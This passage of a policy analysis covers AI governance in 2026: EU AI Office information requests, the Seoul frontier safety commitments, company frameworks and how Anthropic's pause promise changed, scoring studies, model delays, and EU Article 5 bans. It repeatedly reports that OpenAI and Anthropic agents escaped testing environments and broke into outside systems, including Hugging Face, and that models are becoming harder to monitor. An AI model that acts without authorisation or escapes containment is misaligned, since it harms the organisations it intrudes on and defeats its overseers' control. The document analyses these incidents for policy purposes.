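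The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

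The office looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations that summer. Both had given it documents voluntarily, but it found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin reported in October. The questions to leading developers included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. By late November, Uuk notes, the Commission was also asking the two companies about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

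Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. The Code's commitment also covers development, but a signatory that breaks it can be fined only if it has also breached the Act.

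Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyber incidents. It may have published the post before the deadline passed, but a supervisor is in a weak position if it learns of an escape from the developer's website.

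### Permission to operate, or grounds for intrusion

One could conclude from the comparison with banks that developers have a right to operate as long as they accept supervision. Bank regulators want large banks to survive because people need their services, and they require these banks to hold extra capital because of their size. A developer that files its reports could claim the same right to train its next model, and this claim becomes stronger as more companies depend on its products. Finance has long had this problem with banks that are "too big to fail", which can take greater risks because they expect a rescue.

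But banking is one of the most closely supervised industries. A company needs a licence before it can take deposits, and supervisors can inspect its books, reject its executives, stop its dividends and close it over a weekend. They have these powers because a bank does not bear the full cost of its failure, and the same reason applies at least as much to a developer whose model could escape. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that systemic risks from frontier models call for a wider duty of care and wider liability, because the models could do widespread harm before anyone deploys them for a specific purpose.

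Banking law as a whole is a better precedent for intrusive oversight than for a right to operate, but the EU borrowed mostly its lighter parts. A developer needs no licence to train or release a model, and it assesses the risk itself before the AI Office sees its report. The European Central Bank has more than a thousand people supervising the euro area's largest banks, while the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36.

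Models also differ from banks in two ways that favour caution. Regulators can tolerate the occasional bank failure because deposit insurance and resolution plans limit the damage, but they have nothing similar for a model running on servers its developer cannot reach. Stopping a model disrupts society least during training, when nobody depends on it yet, whereas people depend on banks to hold their wages. However, it is least certain at that stage that the Act applies.

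## Do the Seoul commitments require any developer to stop?

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must hold back a model whose systemic risks it judges unacceptable. Several of the code's signatories had made a similar promise a year earlier in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. These commitments require a developer to stop in one situation, but the developer decides whether that situation has arisen, and nobody can fine it for deciding wrongly.

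### The eight paragraphs

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. By February 2025 the UK government had extended the list to 20 companies, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

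Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies undertake to:

1. Assess a model's risks across its lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
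2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below it.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises.
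7. Publish how they are carrying them out, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.
8. Explain how outsiders are involved in judging the risks, "if at all".

In the fourth paragraph of the Seoul commitments, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if, "in the extreme", no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds. This promise goes further than the G7's Hiroshima Code and, unlike most of the AI Act, also covers development.

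The companies write the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries promised to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but they have not agreed on any. The companies' commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a dangerous model can fall out of scope when a rival releases a more advanced one, as under the AI Act.

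The introduction to the commitments contains a larger loophole. It allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies explain the change publicly. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that this promise may evolve too.

### From promise to procedure

Most company frameworks turn the commitments into a four-step procedure. The company first defines a capability threshold, which is a dangerous ability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then tests each new model for that ability. If the model has it, or the company cannot rule it out, the company applies the safeguards specified for that threshold. Finally, executives decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

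In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its framework led it to add stricter filters and better protection against theft, but it still released the model.

The procedure leaves much to the company's judgement, as a current threshold shows. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns sabotage by misaligned models. The fourth is for models that automate research, because AI that speeds up its own development could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

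A model can reach the research threshold in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do the same work for $4 billion would qualify.

Under the second, AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Anthropic gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and also make their algorithms three times as efficient:

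Normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

Twice the rate, or two years' progress in one: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

A measured increase of 60-fold would therefore fall short, while a 90-fold increase would pass. The company must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. If it had hired many more researchers that year, it could reasonably disagree with an outsider about the cause.

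If Anthropic concludes that a model has passed, it plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, test the model's behaviour and publish a report on the risks. It also recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its model will not help even a state-backed team cause a catastrophe, but it does not unconditionally commit to doing so itself. Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether to proceed.

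If their case depends heavily on the claim that rivals are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. If the public version omits important information, an outside expert must review the report. The expert receives it within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the comments may come after the decision.

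Anthropic promises to delay the model in one clearly defined case, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one. It will then wait until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also makes commitments for cases when it can be confident that its competitors are meeting the same standard. Anthropic has no duty to stop if a careless rival is close behind, although it "would strongly consider pausing".

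### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's policy was once much stricter. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

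Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite adds that some of the old requirements distorted the company's safety work, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, points out in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

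Critics saw a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments worthless, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep.

The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. By 2026 the promise was closer to requiring a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model did not cross the older version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic therefore removed the duty to pause while it was becoming less sure that its models were below the threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that it changed the rule to avoid having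 to obey it.

Anthropic had made smaller adjustments before. After a review in 2024, it reported that it had finished some evaluations three days late and had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders, eight days before first applying that standard to a model. Other changes tightened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

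### The other frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the 2025 editions of four other developers' policies. The developers revise these documents from time to time.

| Company and edition | When it would hold a model back | Main changes | Exception for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained | Dropped the unilateral pause; added risk reports and outside review | Explicit |
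| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, "Critical" capability also during development | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | Explicit: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Until an internal review finds the risk of a dangerous capability acceptable | Added manipulation and resistance to human control; extended reviews to some internal uses | In its February 2025 edition, adoption of its protocols "may depend" on other developers |
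| Meta, February 2025 | No release at "high" risk; stops development at "critical" risk | First edition | Implicit, through the word "uniquely" |
| xAI, August 2025 | If the model fails numerical tests for deployment | Replaced a draft from February 2025 | None that sets a general rule |

OpenAI attaches conditions to its exception. Before it lowers its requirements, it must confirm that the overall danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. These terms are better than an unconditional right to follow competitors, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

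Meta made the plainest promise to stop, but its "critical" level applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Meta's model would not meet that condition if a criminal could get the same help from another company's model. The second developer to reach a dangerous capability could therefore stay below the critical level, even if the first had reached it.

The xAI framework had the clearest numerical thresholds. The company would deploy a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests on restricted subjects and lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. An outsider could check both figures, but the MASK threshold is very permissive, since a model that lied in 45 percent of cases would pass.

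### What the scoring studies found

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and three colleagues published the most detailed comparison of the frameworks, scoring the twelve that companies had issued by then against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or named a capability that would make them pause development. Both steps are close to what the second and fourth Seoul paragraphs call for. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework that the researchers could score.

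The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts judged eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Meta and xAI each received a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent loss of control of very advanced AI. The institute favours restraint, and the grades depend on the panel's judgement, but the low marks agree with those given by Stelling and her colleagues.

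Both studies mostly assess what companies have written or disclosed. It is harder to measure whether companies keep their promises. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues used public evidence to score how well 16 companies had kept the pledges they made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but the average was slightly above half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 percent. That figure probably understates what companies did, because some may have had good security that they kept secret.

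Individual failures to follow the Seoul commitments are easier to document. At the Paris summit, xAI had only a draft framework, and it missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing its safety tests at the same time. Google replied that it was honouring them. Neither company paid a penalty, and the governments that announced the commitments did not rule on either case.

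### Models that developers held back

Developers have delayed or restricted several models since Seoul, for different reasons.

| Date | What the developer did | Reason | Role of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI postponed a model whose weights anyone could download | More safety tests, since it could not take the weights back | Partial: it tested a deliberately misused version against its thresholds |
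| February 2026 | OpenAI limited developers' access to GPT-5.3-Codex at launch | Danger of misuse for cyberattacks | Direct: the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity |
| April 2026 | Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | Exceptional skill at finding security holes | None: it stated that its policy did not require this |
| By September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training | Agents had taken unauthorised action on the internet | The incidents prompted it |
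| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks | Safeguards against unauthorised hacking | Anthropic presented it as voluntary |

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a company. OpenAI had defined a capability level in advance, treated the model as having reached it, and delayed access for some customers. But the delay was short and applied to only one form of access, and ChatGPT subscribers could use the model from the first day.

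Anthropic showed much more restraint with Mythos Preview than its framework required. The framework has no threshold for hacking, so the company had to use its own judgement. Anthropic deserves credit for that restraint, but another chief executive could have decided differently without breaking any rule.

The training pauses came closest to the promise in the fourth Seoul paragraph, because they affected development. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies temporarily halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, after agents in testing environments had acted without permission. The companies stopped only after the agents had reached other people's systems, and the earlier evaluations had not led them to stop sooner.

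In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The delay in November followed. Amodei announced it in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes the voluntary actions Anthropic has taken towards them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

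*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in "general release", which would still allow the company to use the model internally, where the summer's incidents began. The pause also appears to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news. One short delay doesn't show how markets would treat a long one, but it weakens the claim that no company can afford to wait.

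Developers can also delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2025 Meta postponed its largest model, Behemoth, reportedly because its performance was disappointing. The number of delayed releases would therefore be a poor measure of developers' restraint.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The latest company pledge has the backing of King Charles III, who invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, developed the text with them in confidence and published it as ten principles on 4 December. Participants included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon.

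Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headlines of the ten principles. None of the headlines sets a condition under which a developer must slow down or stop. The first is that AI is "an essential engine of human progress", the second that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", and the fifth that human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate". The others cover topics including transparency, fair sharing of benefits, work and education. Each principle also comes with "practical implications", such as a right to appeal to a human being when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health or justice.

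The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim of the principles is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". Thesis9 describes them as voluntary and notes that no body will check whether companies follow them. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said developers must ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this would commit OpenAI to waiting whenever safety work falls behind, but it is a remark in a press release, and OpenAI would decide whether safety had fallen behind.

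The headlines commit companies to less restraint than the Seoul text did two and a half years earlier. A company that signed in Seoul at least had to define an intolerable risk, whereas "prudence" can describe almost any decision a company has thought about first. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that, in the same week, the White House set deadlines for safety teams, internal controls and outside evaluators under its own September accord with developers.

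### Does a self-set threshold restrain or license?

A threshold can restrain a company even if the company wrote it. Employees can cite it when a manager wants to launch early, and journalists can compare it with what the company did. Setting it also forces executives to think about a danger before a finished model and an impatient sales team make caution harder.

The same threshold also permits the release of any model below it. A developer that reports that its model "did not reach" a dangerous level has given a reason for releasing it, in terms the developer chose. If the model does reach that level, the developer usually adds safeguards and then releases it. So far these frameworks have worked mainly as conditional licences. They have added protections and sometimes weeks of delay, but no developer has publicly abandoned a frontier model because its framework required it to.

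Perhaps every model so far could be made safe enough, in which case even a good framework would not have stopped any of them. The agents that escaped in 2026 make this harder to believe, and outsiders cannot check it because developers hold most of the evidence. Companies may also have dropped dangerous projects without announcing it, although they would have good reason to publicize that kind of caution.

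The law now gives some of these promises more weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The EU's Code, unlike Anthropic's policy, makes no exception for cases where a competitor is careless. Both arrangements still rely heavily on criteria that the developer writes. They could even encourage vague commitments, since a company that makes fewer specific promises is less likely to violate one. Anthropic already addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its policy.

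Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision to its chief executive and one other officer, but in it Anthropic also writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

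## Where can an outright ban fit in risk-based rules?

A ban holds until lawmakers lift it, whereas a developer can rewrite its own promise to stop, as Anthropic did. In a law that sorts AI by risk, a ban most obviously belongs in the top tier. If bans can go only there, anyone who wants to outlaw a dangerous kind of AI has to describe it in terms that fit the tier. In the EU, where the top tier is a list of specific practices, they would have to describe it as a practice.

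### The ten practices in Article 5

*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) explains that the top tier is for practices that always endanger the EU's fundamental rights and values. The list in Article 5 had eight entries when it took effect in February 2025. The last two entries in the table have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Prohibited practice | Main limits |
|---|---|
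| Distorting people's decisions through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Only if significant harm follows or is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour | Only if significant harm follows or is likely |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
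| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras for recognition databases | Only if the scraping is untargeted |
| Recognising emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses stay legal |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data stays legal |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three groups of exceptions |
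| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | General image generators are legal with adequate safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same, plus defences in national law, such as police investigations |

The limits of a ban matter. Under the first entry in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, for example, a deceptive chatbot stays legal if it is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

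Live facial recognition was one of the hardest entries to negotiate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it in public places without exceptions, but national governments wanted to keep it for their police. Under the compromise, police may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder and armed robbery. A country must first pass a law allowing this, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can begin at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. The entry prohibits only the use of these systems, so companies can still sell them under the high-risk rules. Police use of the same software on recorded footage is also in the high-risk tier.

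All ten entries concern something people do with AI, and none prohibits a system just for being able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a power station's control system. In 2025 one member state suggested adding systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that other EU laws seemed to cover the danger, and marked the idea for further monitoring. Even that entry would have depended on the developer's intentions, so a general coding model with the same skill would have stayed legal.

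The two additions of 2026 come closest to banning a capability. Under the European Union's amending regulation, a provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden images. Nor may it sell a system without adequate safeguards if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A general image generator can therefore be illegal to sell because of what it can do, but its provider can make it legal by adding filters. Under a recital, providers should remain free to develop the technical capability itself.

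Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, called it an "outright ban" in a statement from European Parliament Research. That is accurate for an app built to undress people in photographs. For a general image generator, the rule is closer to a duty to mitigate risk with a much larger fine, so lawmakers have in effect put a risk-management duty in the prohibited tier.

### From scandal to ban in eleven months

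The Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III itself, but only a new law can change the list of bans in Article 5. The Commission has to review that list every year and missed the first deadline in August 2025.

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photographs of clothed people into sexual images. They published vast numbers of these images, some of which showed children. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban such apps, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Spain made a similar proposal to the other governments that month. By 11 February, Spain and France had each drafted a paragraph for Article 5, as Agence Europe's *France and Spain want to amend AI Act* reported.

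They could add the ban to the Digital Omnibus, which the EU was already negotiating, instead of starting a new bill. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, contained no such ban. But Germany and Slovakia joined France and Spain in threatening to block the whole package without one. The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March and Parliament followed the next day, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had meanwhile confirmed, in a letter to a member of Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

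The Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) dates the final deal to 7 May. The ban began to apply less than eleven months after the 57 members wrote their letter, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to adoption.

The Commission's overdue review came out on 20 May, two weeks after negotiators had agreed on the ban, and identified sexual deepfakes as a possible gap. Until then, the review process had created little pressure for new bans. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most saw no need to change Article 5. Only slightly more than a tenth of the 547 respondents to a public consultation suggested additions.

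The review's method was also poorly suited to dangers that have not yet materialised. For a new ban, officials required that a practice undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that Article 5 does not cover, and that other EU laws leave a gap. They then went through 3,791 incidents from an OECD database and excluded those in which the risk was only hypothetical. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, but has not yet done so, would be excluded. The next review could consider the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because the break-in actually happened. But hacking is already illegal in the EU, and officials gave existing law as their reason for not taking up the malware proposal.

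Some supporters of strict AI rules objected to how lawmakers passed the ban. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine civil society groups, accepts that the harm is severe but argues that legislators rushed the ban and bypassed the annual review. The groups fear that political majorities can use the same shortcut to weaken protections. Their fear has some basis, because the Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. But the annual review was already late, and waiting for it would have left the apps legal for longer.

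A ban also needs enforcement. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026), nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on the day the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the providers had known the date since July. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading.

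### Stopping one model at a time

The AI Act also lets the European Commission act against a general-purpose model that is not on any list. Under *Article 93*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, it may request that a provider restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks the same fines as it would for breaking its other duties.

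Before the Commission asks a provider to reduce a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation of the model that raises "serious and substantiated concern". The wording on withdrawal does not repeat this condition, so the Commission may have more freedom there. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the provider offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This procedure gives the provider a good chance to keep its model on the market.

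Article 93 can achieve some of what a ban does, but only for one model at a time. If the Commission withdrew a model that helps beginners make nerve agents, a rival could keep selling an equally dangerous one until the Commission had made a separate case against it. If the first developer had released its model's weights for public download, a recall would not remove the copies. Withdrawal also applies only to the market, so a developer could keep running a withdrawn model in its own laboratory.

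National authorities have a similar power over high-risk systems. If a system meets all the requirements but still endangers people, they can order its provider to remove the danger, so compliance does not give a company an absolute right to sell. But the authority again has to find a problem with a particular system before it can act, whereas a ban in Article 5 applies to everyone in advance.

### A duty to consider a ban

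Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe's convention requires states to consider a moratorium or ban on uses they find incompatible with the values the treaty protects, but the convention does not list any prohibited practices. A government could apply this duty to a practice nobody had thought of in 2024, without amending the treaty. It could also choose a moratorium, which suits a technology that may become safe later.

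The weakness is that the state decides both whether a use is incompatible and what to do about it. For example, border police in a country outside the EU might use AI to judge from travellers' faces whether they are lying. If the government thinks the system is compatible with human rights, it doesn't have to assess anything further. If it thinks the system is incompatible, it must consider a ban but may decide that better training for the police is enough. Opponents of the system would at least have a treaty provision to cite when they ask the government for its reasons.

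Like Article 5, Article 16(4) concerns uses of AI. The Hiroshima Code's passage on unacceptable development also covers how companies build AI, but the code is voluntary. The convention does not stop a state from going further than it requires, so a government could ban the training of certain models under its own law, though Article 16(4) would not be the basis for that ban.

### What campaigners want to prohibit

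The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories include over 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, among them ten Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The organisers give examples of possible red lines, though the call does not commit signatories to a particular list. Some examples are uses, such as mass surveillance or letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, and others are behaviours, such as a system that copies itself without human authorisation or that people cannot shut down. Governments had not concluded such an agreement by early December 2026.

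EU lawmakers could add mass surveillance to Article 5 in the usual form. Nuclear weapons would need a separate agreement, because the AI Act does not apply to military uses. The nudification ban is a possible model for a ban on self-copying. A new entry could prohibit the sale of any system whose training or capabilities make unauthorised copying to outside servers a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the system has adequate safeguards. Authorities could test for this by running the system many times on a closed network and counting how often it copies itself.

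This entry would apply only once a company offered the system for sale or put it into service, but OpenAI's agent escaped during testing. To cover that case, lawmakers would have to extend the ban to training and remove part of the Act's exemption for research. They would also have to decide whether safeguards can make the system legal. If so, the red line becomes another duty to mitigate. Otherwise, the ban could outlaw almost any capable software agent, since system administrators routinely copy files between servers. EDRi similarly worries that the nudification ban might make providers of general-purpose systems liable merely because misuse is technically possible. A workable entry would probably have to cover a system's tendency to copy itself without permission, which is harder to measure than its ability to do so.

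The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people have signed, among them Hinton, Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

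As with systemic risk, a law would need a proxy such as training compute. Suppose lawmakers prohibited training runs of more than 10^27 operations without a permit. By the Commission's approximation for language models, a developer planning 2 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^14) = 1.2 × 10^27

The developer could not begin without a permit. The 10^27 figure is only an illustration, and it would share the weaknesses of the AI Act's compute threshold. Lawmakers would also have to define consensus and public support in terms an official can check, perhaps as a vote by a scientific panel followed by one in parliament.

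Drafted this way, the prohibition would resemble the default bans on new medicines and nuclear reactors. It is less absolute than a red line, because the signatories accept that superintelligence could become legal. It is also compatible with risk-based regulation, although the AI Act would need a new tier that requires developers to obtain approval before training.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, became another target in September 2026. The OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the UN warned that advanced systems were close to this ability. They urged the industry to slow down until it had robust safety standards. AI Safety Connect, which organises AI safety meetings around diplomatic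 events, issued a statement on it that month.

The Future of Life Institute's president, Aguirre (2026), also demanded in *Statement* a halt to developing "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement". He asked every country to require licences before development and before release, to make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to exclude from its market companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

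A halt to self-improvement is especially difficult to write into a risk tier, because the activity takes place inside a company and may involve no product or customer. The law would have to distinguish between an engineer accepting a few lines of model-written code and a process in which models design, train and test their successors. Anthropic's policy already sets one possible threshold, the point at which progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Lawmakers could adopt a similar threshold and require a halt where Anthropic requires a report. They would then need inspectors with access to the company's records, since outsiders cannot see how much of its research is automated.

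A rule excluding companies from a market would be easier to draft and could give countries without leading AI companies some influence. Aguirre notes that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so an agreement including the United States looked unlikely. The EU could still bar a company from selling its models in Europe if it trained them in a prohibited way. This would make such training less profitable, but would not stop it.

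### Does a short list permit everything else?

A list of ten bans might suggest that everything else is acceptable. The AI Act gives this argument some legal support, because one of its aims is to let companies sell AI throughout the EU under the same rules. Under its opening recital, member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. It authorises some restrictions, such as stricter national rules on live facial recognition and better protection for workers. But EU law could well prevent a national parliament from banning another use.

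EDRi gives two examples of what the list leaves out. Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, although employers and schools may not. European companies may also develop and export systems that are illegal to sell in the EU.

Several respondents to the European Commission's consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, because it lacked evidence that treating such systems as high-risk was insufficient to protect people's rights. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that risk management has failed. They cannot easily do this yet, because the high-risk duties for these systems do not apply until December 2027. The high-risk rules have become a reason not to ban these systems, even though nobody has yet seen whether the rules work.

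A practice that Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not ban may still be illegal. The Act leaves prohibitions in other EU laws intact, and fraud committed with AI is still fraud. The high-risk tier also imposes duties that companies would not otherwise have. But the Article 5 list arguably makes permission the default and puts the burden of proof on those who want another ban.

Supporters of a short list can reply that extending a list is easier than creating one. Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade blog, sees the nudification ban as a model for future prohibitions, in which lawmakers identify an application, define the harm and add the ban to the Act. The speed of the 2026 amendment supports the supporters' argument, because lawmakers already had a list, an enforcement procedure and a scale of fines, and only needed to agree on a few new paragraphs.

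The precedent is much weaker for catastrophic risk. The nudification ban had identifiable victims, a familiar product and few defenders, and it happened to coincide with a bill that governments wanted to pass. Lawmakers could also leave image generators on sale with better filters, so no large developer had to give up a model. A ban on self-copying or self-improving systems would cost the most powerful companies a great deal, and it would have to pass before the harm it is meant to prevent. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in might persuade some legislators, but those who saw no need to change the list before the Grok incident may want to wait for a more serious one.

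## Do proportionality clauses favour permission?

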